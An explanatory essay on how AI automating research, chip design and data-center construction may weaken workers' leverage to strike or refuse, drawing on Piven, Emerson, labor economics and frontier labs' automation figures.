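# Workers' leverage over AI development as AI automates research, chip design and construction

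## What power do people have when they can refuse to cooperate?

The companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depend on people who could decline to take part. Researchers design and train the AI models, engineers design the chips that run them, and construction workers build the data centers, the warehouse-sized buildings that hold the chips. These workers can refuse to cooperate by striking, slowing down, resigning or turning down a particular task. Refusing gives them leverage, the ability to win a concession, when it would cost the company more than conceding would. If a stoppage would cost a company $5 million a week, its workers have the leverage to win a demand that would cost it $1 million a week, but not one that would cost $20 million a week.

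AI systems have begun to do parts of AI research, chip design and construction, so workers' refusal to do this work may eventually hurt the companies less. That matters for wages and jobs, and it may also affect whether anyone outside company leadership can slow AI development. It may also bear on the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, which holds that people lose influence over economies, cultures and states step by step as AI replaces their participation.

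### One company and three workforces

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable AI models. Training means using huge amounts of data to adjust a model's internal numbers until it does its tasks well, and inference means running the finished model to answer users. OpenAI needs researchers to decide what to train and how, and to work out what went wrong when a training run fails.

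OpenAI also needs chip designers. In *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil LLM-optimized inference chip* (2026), it presented its first chip, Jalapeño, which it designed with the chipmaker Broadcom to run large language models. Cherney (2026), in *OpenAI unveils custom chip it designed with Broadcom*, reported for Reuters that OpenAI wants to build up its infrastructure faster. The company plans several generations of the chip, so it will need designers again.

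Workers also have to build the data centers that house the chips. Obando (2026), in *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center*, put the workforce at around 700 union tradespeople for one 250-acre campus in Stargate, OpenAI's data center program. OpenAI is developing the campus with the software company Oracle. The $16 billion project works out to about $23 million per worker, though most of the money presumably goes to things other than labor. Hunt and McAfee (2026), in *Officials say data centers can boost local economies*, described another Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, as still under construction in August 2026. That site should become one of the largest data centers in the world.

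Workers who refuse to cooperate can delay a company's next AI model, chip or data center, but they can't shut down the AI it already runs. If OpenAI's researchers stopped work, ChatGPT would still answer questions, because a finished model needs no new research to run, but work on the next model would slow or stall. If the chip designers stopped, chips already in production would still arrive and OpenAI could keep buying from other chipmakers, but the next generation of its own chip would be delayed. If the tradespeople walked off, data centers under construction would stay unfinished and there would be nowhere to install new chips. Some of these delays would affect the company sooner than others.

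OpenAI said its own models sped up work on Jalapeño, which took nine months from design to production.

### Dependence runs both ways

Frances Fox Piven, an American political scientist and sociologist, has spent much of her career studying how people without money or office ever win anything. Most theories trace power to resources such as wealth, weapons, prestige or a post at the top of a big institution. People at the top of society hold most of these resources, so they should also hold most of the power, and Piven agrees that they usually do. But the theories don't easily explain exceptions, such as the American strikers of the 1930s who won a legal framework for unions.

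Piven's explanation, set out at length in *Challenging Authority* (2006), starts from the fact that societies run on specialized cooperation, so anyone who contributes has some hold over the people who depend on that contribution. Employers control jobs but need workers to staff the assembly line, landlords own fields but need tenants to farm them, and democratic governments have police and troops but also need votes. In her presidential address to the American Sociological Association, *Can Power from Below Change the World?*, Piven (2008) preferred to call this interdependent power. Wealth and force are concentrated at the top, but interdependent power is potentially everywhere, since even people with none of the usual assets "do things on which others depend".

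People use this power by withdrawing their contribution, which Piven calls disruption. Disruption in this sense need not be noisy or violent. At the Boston Tea Party, a large crowd watched in silence while the tea went into the harbor, and investors can pull their money out of a country quietly. A researcher who declines to work on a project is disruptive even if nobody outside the building hears of it. A rally at the front gate may win publicity and raise morale, but it is disruptive only if it interrupts something.

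The example of the investors also shows that employers have interdependent power of their own. Workers need wages as much as the company needs work. The employer also has an advantage, because a company can often act as one body from the start, while its workers have to organize first.

### Why the power usually goes unused

Societies mostly don't drift toward equality, even though this kind of power is widespread. Piven argues that the power "usually remains latent" because people have to get past several obstacles before they can use it.

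People can use their power to refuse only if they see that they have it. People commonly give more credit to an entrepreneur's capital than to a worker's labor, and more to a husband's pay than to a wife's housework. An electrician on a data center site may not think of the job as AI development. A researcher surely does, but one of hundreds can easily conclude that their own work makes no difference.

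Refusing to cooperate also tends to mean breaking rules. Rules make cooperation possible, and people with wealth and force have had most of the say in writing them, from medieval statutes that tied laborers to their masters to present-day bans on strikes by public employees. Some rules protect workers, such as laws that set out when a strike is legal, but these also limit strikes. The tradespeople on the Stargate campus that Obando described will work under a project labor agreement, a contract between unions and builders that sets terms for a whole construction project. Such agreements normally forbid strikes while the project lasts, so the tradespeople get union terms but give up the legal use of their strongest leverage when it would have the most effect.

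Workers also usually need to coordinate, because a single resignation rarely stops anything. Mines and factories used to make this easier by putting people with the same grievances in the same place, although Piven warns against making too much of this, since street crowds have formed quickly among strangers. The people who make AI possible have no common workplace. A researcher in San Francisco and a pipefitter in Abilene have different employers and very different pay, and probably no way to reach an agreement with each other.

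Other loyalties, such as religion, get in the way of people refusing to cooperate, or sometimes help them do it. Methodist preachers in early nineteenth-century England threatened the Luddites, textile workers who attacked factories and machines, with eternal punishment. In Poland in the 1980s, the church supported the Solidarity movement.

Strikers also have to be able to eat, pay rent and withstand whatever the other side does for as long as the strike lasts. Piven's example is the Pullman strike of 1894. The Pullman company, which made railroad sleeping cars, cut wages several times and then fired a committee of workers who had asked for relief. The whole workforce walked out, and the American Railway Union started a nationwide boycott of trains that carried Pullman cars. This was close to an ideal use of interdependent power because the workers saw what they contributed, acted together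 and had the support of Chicago's mayor. But the railroad owners complained of interference with the mail, the attorney general drew up an injunction, and federal troops broke the strike and destroyed the union.

In Pennsylvania in 1936, by contrast, the lieutenant governor told steelworkers they could count on government relief if they struck, and the governor promised never to use state troops to break a strike. Piven thinks elections explain much of the difference in how governments respond to strikes, because officials hold back when they fear that voters sympathize with the strikers. So workers' power to stop work depends partly on support from voters outside the workplace.

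The last obstacle is the threat of exit. An employer facing a strike can move the plant or hire other people. Piven's 2008 address treats this as one more reprisal to endure, but the 2006 book treats it separately. That seems the better choice for AI, because workers can outlast a reprisal, but waiting does not help if the employer really has found a replacement. Piven notes that when English manufacturers turned from hand looms to machines, they still needed the working class but not the men who had woven by hand, because women and children could work in the new mills. The weavers' solidarity and methods of bargaining wore away along with their jobs.

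### Emerson's formula

The sociologist Richard Emerson had already put the point about replacement into a general form. Power, as Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, insisted, belongs to a relation between two parties and never to one party alone, so that "X has power" means nothing until someone adds over whom. His central statement is an equation:

Pab = Dba

In Emerson's theory, the power of A over B (Pab) equals B's dependence on A (Dba). Emerson defines power as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, whether or not A ever tries. B's dependence rises in proportion to how much B wants the things that A can supply or withhold. It falls as those things become available elsewhere, though an expensive or clumsy alternative reduces it only a little. B's power over A likewise equals A's dependence on B (Pba = Dab), and the difference between the two powers is one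 side's power advantage. Emerson did not specify exactly how wants and alternatives combine, so the theory can predict whether power will rise or fall, but not by how much.

Emerson illustrated this with two children who are each other's only playmates and take turns at everything. Then a third child moves into the neighborhood and makes friends with just one of them. Emerson predicts that the one with the new friend will slowly come to dominate his old friend, who will say yes more often than before. This can happen without either of them understanding it, and even though the old friend is no worse a playmate than he was.

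Automation reduces workers' power by improving their employer's fallback, meaning whatever it can use in place of the people who refuse. A frontier lab's fallback includes managers, contractors and new hires, and now also AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision. An agent told to fix a fault in a program, for example, can read the code, change it, run the tests and try again if they fail. The lab wants working code as much as ever and its researchers are as good as ever, but they have less power over it to the extent that it can get some of the code without them. How much less depends on whether agents can do the bottleneck tasks, which limit total output because doing more of the other tasks cannot make up for them.

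Workers' leverage also depends on how much their employer wants the work done. A company that has put $16 billion into a building site badly wants it finished, and the more it stakes on AI, the more it stands to lose if the workers it still needs refuse to cooperate. The remaining workers' leverage could therefore rise for a while, even as AI takes over tasks around them. Workers also depend on their employers, which limits their leverage. A researcher with offers from rival labs can more easily refuse, but there may be fewer such offers if those labs use the same agents.

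Emerson lists four ways a weaker party can restore the balance of power: wanting less from the stronger party, finding other partners, making itself more valued, or forming a coalition that denies the stronger party its alternatives. Labor unions are his example of a coalition. A union can try to sign up the people an employer would otherwise hire as replacements, but if the replacement is software, the union would have to win limits on its use by contract or by law.

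He also thinks societies value physicists above plumbers mainly because physicists are harder to replace, rather than because their work is more important. If that is right, AI researchers could lose their high standing, and the power that comes with it, once they become easier to replace.

Piven was more hopeful about globalization, an earlier change of this kind. It made it easy for employers to abandon workers in rich countries, but she argued that it also made employers depend on other workers along long, fragile supply chains. When Peruvian copper miners struck in May 2007, the price of copper in New York rose to its highest level in 11 months. Employers had come to depend on different people, as they had when mills replaced weavers. AI may shift some of this dependence from people to software, but it won't shift all of it, at least at first, because AI agents run on chips, and the chips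 need buildings and electricity. A lab that automates its research may for a time depend more on chip designers and electricians.

### Can disruption hold what it wins?

Critics of Piven have objected more to her view of how to use this power than to her account of where it comes from. In *Poor People's Movements* (1977), she and Richard Cloward argued that leaders who try to turn a protest into a formal organization waste its best moment, because they recruit members while the disruption that frightened the authorities dies down. The historian Eric Hobsbawm accepted much of this in his 1978 review of the book in The New York Review of Books. He agreed that mass union membership in the 1930s was a result of workers' mobilization, not its cause.

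But Hobsbawm thought that gains without organization vanish. In 1948 rebellious laborers in the Peruvian highlands forced collective contracts on the great estates, but the contracts soon disappeared and few people besides historians remembered them. American workers kept some of their gains from the 1930s because they had formed permanent unions. Hobsbawm argued that organizations prove their worth after the initial fight. Protesters also need a body that can decide what to ask for. Without one, the people making the concession will design it to suit themselves. Massad's critique *Disruption, Organization, and Reform* (*Dissent*, 1980) adds that support from third parties matters more than the level of protest, and that formal organization does give industrial workers power.

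Piven's later work contains a reply of sorts. She grants that reforms wear away once protest subsides, but argues that they rarely disappear entirely and that without disruption there would have been nothing to defend. She also credits organized labor's influence in elections with protecting some of the gains of the 1930s for decades, which concedes quite a lot to Hobsbawm. *Frances Fox Piven, Challenging Authority*, a review of the 2006 book in the journal *Logos*, also finds a hint in it that old victories can help in new fights, as the constitutional amendments passed after the Civil War helped the civil rights movement almost a century later.

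This is a fair defense for the cases Piven studied, where people could rebel, lose some of their gains and rebel again because others still needed them. It is weaker for workers whose employer may have found a substitute by the time their gains start to erode. Those workers might be able to use their leverage only once, so before their first refusal ends they would need answers to Hobsbawm's questions about who writes down the terms and who enforces them later.

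## How does automation weaken that power?

Automation can weaken workers' leverage before anyone loses a job. Suppose a lab's engineers write all of its code this year, and next year AI agents could write most of it. The lab may keep every engineer, but a strike would disrupt its work less, and both sides would know that when they next negotiated.

Workers who do the remaining tasks may still gain leverage for a while. This depends mostly on how well the company could manage without them and how much its other work relies on theirs.

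### A better fallback

In *Losing Leverage* (2023), Cynthia Estlund, a professor of labor law at New York University, argues that workers' power depends mainly on how easily workers and employers can replace each other. In her account, employees are strong when their departure would cost the employer a lot and when they could easily find a comparable job. This is close to Emerson's account of dependence, applied to the job market.

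Since the 1970s, large American companies have made their employees much easier to replace. They contracted out cleaning, security and manufacturing, moved plants to places with lower wages and weaker unions, and turned full-time jobs into part-time ones. Technology helped with much of this. Apple, for example, can hold distant factories to strict quality standards without employing the people who work in them. Estlund treats automation as one more of these strategies. She quotes the investment banker Steven Berkenfeld, who said chief executives now ask, "Can I automate it? If not, can I outsource it?"

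These options weaken workers even if the employer never uses them. Estlund, a legal scholar, calls this the "replacement-threat effect" and compares it to the way some nonunion companies raise pay because their workers might otherwise form a union. She offers it as a hypothesis and doesn't test it.

Economists have found some support for the idea that the threat of automation weakens workers' bargaining power. Leduc and Liu (2024), in *Automation, Bargaining Power*, built a business cycle model in which the threat holds back pay by weakening workers in wage talks. Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, combined American survey data on wages with an index of how easily machines could do the work of each occupation. The threat lowered wages even where employers had not adopted the machines, and reduced the extra pay workers got for experience.

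Unions seem to change the size of this effect, but the evidence conflicts on the direction. In *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, Byambasuren (2025) estimated that workers at an average German manufacturer receive 79 cents of each additional euro they bring in. In parts of East Germany with weaker unions, employers in regions more exposed to industrial robots gained power over workers in routine jobs. Arnoud, however, found that wages fell more where unions were stronger. This may be because strong American unions had won more extra pay, so their members had more to lose. The two papers also measured different things, since Arnoud looked at wages and Byambasuren at the gap between wages and what workers produce.

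A fallback matters most during a strike. The US Supreme Court accepted in 1938 that employers may permanently replace workers who strike over pay or conditions. Nearly every other advanced democracy forbids or restricts this. Estlund thinks employers' growing use of this right since the 1970s helped make private-sector strikes rare.

The law is less clear on whether an American employer may permanently replace strikers with machines. Gantt argues in *Automation as Retaliation* that if an employer starts automating the work during a strike, the authorities should presume retaliation unless the employer can prove a legitimate business reason. Such a presumption might slow an employer that turns to automation only once a strike begins, but it would do much less to stop one that had prepared. A company can start more copies of an AI agent far faster than it can recruit and train people, as long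 as it has the chips and has already tried the agents on that kind of work. So how well a company could get through a strike depends largely on the automation it has already done.

### Fewer people, shared skills and closer monitoring

Automation also reduces the number of people whose refusal matters. If AI agents take over the work of 90 out of 100 engineers, those 90 can no longer slow the company down by refusing to do it, even if the other ten still can.

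High pay can hide workers' loss of leverage. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models an economy close to full automation, in which workers' total income can collapse because few human jobs remain, even if average pay in those jobs holds up. Very high salaries for a few researchers are therefore weak evidence that workers in general still have leverage.

Workers are harder to replace when they know things that other people don't, but AI can spread that knowledge. For example, a company can record how its best engineers find faults and use the records to train agents or guide beginners. Many workers seem to worry about this. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) reports survey results in which 45% gave fear of becoming replaceable as their reason for holding back from company AI, and 13% admitted pretending to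 use an AI tool while doing the task by hand. This kind of refusal stops working once a colleague with the same knowledge cooperates.

Engineers who spend years checking code written by AI agents may get worse at writing it themselves, which would leave them with less skill to withhold from their employer. But if only a few people could still understand a system without AI help, the company would depend heavily on them whenever the AI failed.

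Monitoring makes it harder for workers to refuse quietly. Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer, economists at the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank that focuses on workers, write that an employer can get people to work hard by paying them well enough that they want to keep the job, or by watching them closely. When watching gets cheaper, employers may do more of it and pay less. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (2024), they give the example of the "black box" in long-haul trucks. Trucking companies first installed it to check that drivers took their required rest, but now they also like it because it helps them pay only for the time when cargo is moving.

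AI researchers may soon have a similar problem. In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* (2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely writes that Google DeepMind's staff in Britain voted to unionize and were considering "research strikes". Researchers would avoid work likely to significantly improve products such as Gemini, Google's AI model, but keep making small updates so that nobody noticed. This only works if managers can't easily tell important work from minor work, and an AI system that reviewed every code change might be able to identify the difference for them.

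Employers can also use AI to read messages between staff. Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, told CNBC that the rise in such monitoring was concerning, partly because it infringes on workers' rights. Monitoring could also reveal a planned strike while workers were still deciding whether to join.

### What keeps running when work stops

When train crews strike, the trains stop that day. AI researchers and data center builders are in a weaker position, because they can cut off only new models and chips. The company can keep using the ones it already has.

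Suppose a company runs one million chips and installs another 20,000 every week. If construction crews strike for two weeks, the company has about 4% fewer chips than planned. After a ten-week strike it has one million instead of 1.2 million, or a sixth fewer, and after fifty weeks it has half as many as planned. It never drops below the million it started with. The crews' leverage therefore depends heavily on how long they can go without wages.

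Automation adds to this problem because existing AI models can now do some of the work that workers would withhold. If a lab's researchers walked out, models they had helped build could keep part of the research going by writing code and running experiments. Earlier models that could only complete sentences could not have done this. OpenAI's models have already sped up the design of one of its chips.

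Even after a data center is built, its chips fail, its cooling systems need repair, and it needs electricity, so the technicians who maintain it have more immediate leverage than the people who built it. New data centers also need new sources of electricity. Jacobin's *Workers have a secret weapon against the AI build-out* (2026) argues that workers who produce gas turbines have powerful leverage, because a disruption to turbine production would have effects throughout the build-out.

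Competition also makes a delay more expensive. A lab whose next model is three months late may lose customers to a rival that releases on time, even though its old model still works. Workers who want to slow AI down therefore face a tradeoff. A strike at one lab puts that lab under pressure from its rivals but may do little to slow the industry. The industry would slow more if workers at every lab went on strike, but each lab would have less reason to give in quickly because its rivals would be delayed too.

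### Technology or weak institutions?

Bivens and Zipperer would object to much of this, because they think technology has had little to do with American workers' loss of bargaining power since 1979. They also think blaming technology excuses the employers and politicians they hold responsible. In their account, workers lost power because unions declined, Congress let the minimum wage erode, and policymakers tolerated high unemployment for long periods.

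People who doubt that technology has displaced workers on a large scale have some good evidence. In the late 1990s the internet spread and productivity growth sped up, yet unemployment fell and pay rose for most workers. The share of employment that shifted between occupations fell from 13.4% in the 1940s to a rate of about 6% per decade after 2000, whereas large-scale displacement should have raised it. Results also differed between countries that had the same computers. Since 2000 the employment rate of Americans with a high school education but no college degree has dropped sharply, while the rate for similar workers in Germany and Britain has risen.

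This is a strong case against blaming computers for what happened to American wages, but it is weaker as a prediction about AI. Bivens and Zipperer expect that if employers had tried to impose the truck black box in the 1950s, the Teamsters, then a far more powerful drivers' union, would have rejected it. That seems right, but the Teamsters had that power because every truck needed a driver. A union would have much less to withhold from a company with driverless trucks. The law could still protect the drivers, but they would then depend on voters rather than on their own ability to stop the trucks. Bivens and Zipperer accept that AI might be the exception, though they saw no evidence of it in March 2024.

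The two explanations also overlap. Estlund's list of ways to replace workers includes the permanent replacement of strikers, which is a legal rule and doesn't involve machines. In *Bargaining Power, Structural Change, and the Falling U.S. Labor Share*, Cauvel and Pacitti (2021) argue that technology, globalization and other large changes reduced workers' share of American income mainly by weakening their bargaining power. They measure that power by how much a worker loses when a job ends. Byambasuren's German results also fit, since robots helped employers most where unions were weak. Most plausibly, technology gives employers a threat, and institutions affect how much they gain from it. Better institutions would therefore help workers a lot while companies still needed their labor for something.

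### Do the last human tasks make workers stronger?

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) describes production in which a mistake in any one of several tasks can ruin the result. The economist Michael Kremer named the theory after the rubber seal whose failure led to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In his model, the qualities of the tasks multiply. If ten workers each get their part right 99% of the time, the product comes out right about 90% of the time. If one of them drops to 50%, the figure falls to about 46%, and the other nine can't make up for it.

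*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better. Those tasks also become more valuable, because more good work now depends on them. Labor income can therefore rise while automation is only partial.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply a similar idea to the whole economy. They call tasks "weak links" when output can never exceed what the scarcest one allows. In their main version, making machines infinitely productive at cognitive work that now accounts for a third of the economy would raise output by only about 18%, because the other tasks would limit it. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that damage to a single link can do great harm. Jones is writing about someone using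 AI to hack a bank or a virology lab, but the same reasoning applies to a strike.

A small example shows how much depends on the links between tasks. Suppose a product requires ten equally important tasks. A person performs each task at a rate of 1 and a machine performs it at 10. If the people strike, managers keep the strikers' tasks going at 0.1. Suppose also that the tasks complement each other, so that output is ten divided by the sum of the inverses of the rates:

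Output = 10 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₁₀)

A slow task has a large inverse, so it holds down total output however fast the others are. This is a version of the formula that Jones and Tonetti use. If the tasks were instead perfect substitutes, output would be the average of the ten rates, and a fast task could make up for a slow one.

| Tasks automated | Normal output (complements) | Output during a strike (complements) | Units lost (complements) | Share lost (complements) | Share lost (substitutes) |
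|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 89% | 8% |
| 9 | 5.3 | 0.9 | 4.3 | 83% | 1% |
| 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

If the tasks are substitutes, workers lose most of their leverage by the time half the tasks are automated. If the tasks are complements, a strike costs the company almost five times as much with nine tasks automated as it did with none. The one remaining worker could in principle win a concession that all ten could not have won before, but once a machine can do the tenth task, a strike costs the company nothing.

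The tenth worker's leverage is less secure than the table suggests, because the table assumes that the company has no better fallback than its managers. If an AI system could do the last task at a rate of 0.5, the company would still prefer the worker, who is twice as fast. But if the worker then went on strike, output would fall from 5.3 to 3.4, a loss of about 34% instead of 83%. If the AI system reached 0.9, the worker would still be faster and keep the job, but would have almost no leverage, because a strike would reduce output by only about 6%.

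Other people can also move into the last task. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, workers move from automated tasks to those that machines can't yet do, and the faster they move, the less those tasks limit output. In the ten-task example, suppose the nine displaced workers join the tenth, so that together they perform the last task at a rate of 10. If all ten strike, output falls from 10 to 0.9, a bigger loss than any in the table, so as a group they have more leverage than ever. But if one of them quits alone, output falls by only about 1%, so each worker has hardly any leverage individually.

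How much employers know about their workers may matter too. *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (2025) models workers who know which tasks they prefer and a company that doesn't. When this gap in knowledge is small, automating one task makes the others cheaper and reduces the surplus that workers generate, but when the gap is large, automation can make the other tasks more expensive and increase that surplus. If employers learn through monitoring what their workers will put up with, automation could become more likely to reduce the surplus.

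### Slow decline or sudden drop

Workers whose leverage declines slowly get some warning, because they win a little less in each negotiation. Workers who do complementary tasks may instead see their leverage grow until shortly before it disappears. The Trades Union Congress, Britain's federation of unions, argues in *Workers actually have significant leverage on AI right now* that current conditions favor workers. That could well be true, but leverage today is weak evidence that workers will have any in five years.

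In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Yale economist Pascual Restrepo models how both patterns could arise in an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do all economically valuable work with computing power. If computing power is scarce, companies automate each kind of work only once doing so is worth the computing power it takes, and wages change smoothly. If computing power is plentiful but nobody knows how to automate a task, companies automate it as soon as someone finds a way. Wages for a skill then drop suddenly when the last task that required it is automated, because people with that skill lose the extra pay they got for being scarce.

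Restrepo uses "bottleneck" for work that must expand for the economy to keep growing, such as energy production and science. He calls the rest supplementary, including crafts and hospitality. In his account, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. People still have paid jobs, and if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, they earn more on average than before AGI. But they can no longer stall anything by stopping work. Restrepo points out that today's economy would collapse if half of us stopped working, but writes, "In the AGI world, we would not be missed." This is the tenth worker's problem on the scale of a whole economy, because people can have jobs and good wages but no power to refuse.

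It may be hard to tell in advance whether workers' share of income will fall. Jones and Tonetti simulate one future in which people always keep 3% of tasks and workers' share rises toward 100%, and another in which machines eventually do everything and the share falls to zero. If automation continues at its historical pace, economic growth looks the same in both for about 75 years. But if all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth in the full-automation economy explodes before 2060.

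Many people in AI expect much faster change than this. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the disagreement is largely about how seriously to take weak links. But even steady progress in AI could produce a sudden jump in automation. Gans and Goldfarb show that a company may have no reason to automate one task alone and then find it worthwhile to automate several at once. Workers who judged their position by what the company had automated so far would not foresee the jump.

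### Easier to organize, or easier to buy off?

If automation leaves a small group of people in charge of the last tasks, they should find it easier to act together than a large workforce would. They may know each other, and more depends on each of them. In the ten-task example with complementary tasks, the company loses about 0.5 units when one worker strikes alone and no tasks are automated, and 4.3 when nine are. Such a group could overcome two of the obstacles Piven described, since its members would see their own power and would need to persuade only a few others.

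But a small group is also cheap to satisfy. Giving 100 workers an extra $1 million each costs a company $100 million, compared with $500 million to give 10,000 workers an extra $50,000 each, and the larger individual raises are much more likely to change workers' minds. Lovely recounts that when DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017, Google raised the salaries and stock awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed.

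If a company buys off workers who want higher pay, they have won what they wanted. If they want the company to drop a military contract or stop building a dangerous model, money only works if it persuades them to give up that demand. Lovely thinks AI workers can influence decisions such as military contracts, but doesn't expect them to turn their employers away from the main goal of automating human work. That goal is worth far more to the companies, so workers would need far more leverage to block it.

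People who have already lost their jobs to automation have an interest in what the remaining workers do, but they have no say in it because they can't strike. The workers who still can may be getting rich. Lovely tells AI researchers that if they succeed in making themselves obsolete, "your leverage goes away first, then ours". A company that expects to automate the last tasks within two years needs to keep those researchers happy only until then, and it can afford to pay them very generously in the meantime.

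## How much of AI research still depends on people?

AI agents now write most of the code at Anthropic and do much of the routine research work there and at OpenAI. People still choose what to work on and which results to trust, and they often have to redirect the agents. If most of the researchers at either company walked out today, its next model would probably be late. But the company could keep more of its research going without them than it could have a year ago.

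### Who does each step

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, divides AI research into six steps. OpenAI's September 2026 post *Research acceleration* sorts the output of the company's own agents in the same way. If a lab wants its next model to make fewer mistakes when it reads long contracts, for example, someone first decides that this is worth a month of work. Someone then designs a method, such as a new kind of practice problem. People or agents build the problems and the code, run the training, and analyze whether the mistakes became rarer without anything else getting worse. Finally, they communicate the result to the team in charge of the main training run, which may or may not use it.

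People still make nearly all the high-level decisions. OpenAI writes that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote, but that share would be small even if agents did all the planning, because a decision to drop a project takes one sentence, while the project's code may run to thousands of lines. Evidence from a much wider group of users supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, made most of those about how to do it.

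People and agents share the design work. Anthropic tested Claude's research judgment by comparing the next step it proposed at difficult moments in real research sessions with the step the researcher chose. According to the news site gentic.news, the best model's proposal was better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives the same percentages for how often Claude "matched" the researcher's judgment, which would be less impressive. Either way, a person had already chosen the project, and researchers probably make their worst choices at difficult moments.

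Models did much worse on a more open design task. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated models for METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier AI systems. They asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

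Agents have automated coding more than any other part of AI research. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. The amount of code is a poor measure of progress, though. Earlier this year, when the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code as in 2024, Anthropic said even that figure almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity.

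Agents also help run experiments. At OpenAI they monitor training runs and are good at finding faults in the company's research systems. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them to work on improving its systems instead. The engineers who held office hours presumably had some leverage when their colleagues couldn't get far without them. They still have jobs, but OpenAI would now lose less if they refused to help.

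OpenAI gives less detail about analysis and communication, although its agents' output grew in every category between January and August. Its researchers post fewer requests in one of the main internal technical support channels, so they seem to be asking agents questions they once asked each other. Analysis probably still needs people when there is no answer key. In another of METR's tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

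### What the labs' figures count

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. OpenAI counts each eight hours that agents run as one agent-workday, including the time run by helper agents that other agents launch. Agents therefore run for 24.8 hours for each eight-hour day that a person works, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. Before June, the agents had run for fewer hours in total than the organization's people worked.

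Agent-workdays measure running time, which can differ a lot from output. If a researcher has three agents work on the same bug for eight hours each and keeps only the best fix, OpenAI has used three agent-workdays and gained one fix. Running time can also include failed attempts and waiting for tests to finish. But an agent can sometimes write in minutes what would take a person all day, so an agent-workday may produce more than a human one.

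Even a real gain in speed can add little value. METR (2026) surveyed people who use AI tools and asked about speed and value separately, because people may use AI for extra tasks that it does quickly but that weren't worth doing before. A researcher who makes 20 charts in the time two used to take is working ten times as fast, but may need only three of the charts.

How often agents need help matters more for workers' leverage. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents completed the tasks researchers gave them, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. A one-line correction counts as an intervention, so some of these tasks might have succeeded without it, but more slowly. The other successful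 tasks needed no help after someone assigned them, and agents could presumably do such tasks during a strike if a manager gave the instructions.

OpenAI says it has built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so its figures about researchers may hide large differences between jobs.

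Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to track how much AI research AI performs. The company, which measures automation by the kind of work, estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, explains what "led" means here and how Anthropic measured it. Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and a person only supervises. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July, and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail.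 Claude then studied how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work Anthropic measured, but did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic therefore still needed people for all of it, though in 26% of the work it needed them mainly as supervisors. These ratings came from a Claude model, which might be too generous to Claude or share its blind spots. They also don't measure how important the work was, so the other 74% could include every bottleneck task. Still, they give a fairly clear picture of which work people could stop by refusing to do their part.

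### How much faster does research go?

METR had the best outside view of whether all this activity produces better models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked inside Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores, the computing power used for training, headcount and AI use. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5, 2026.

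METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests of AI. Scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. However, Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analyzing the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

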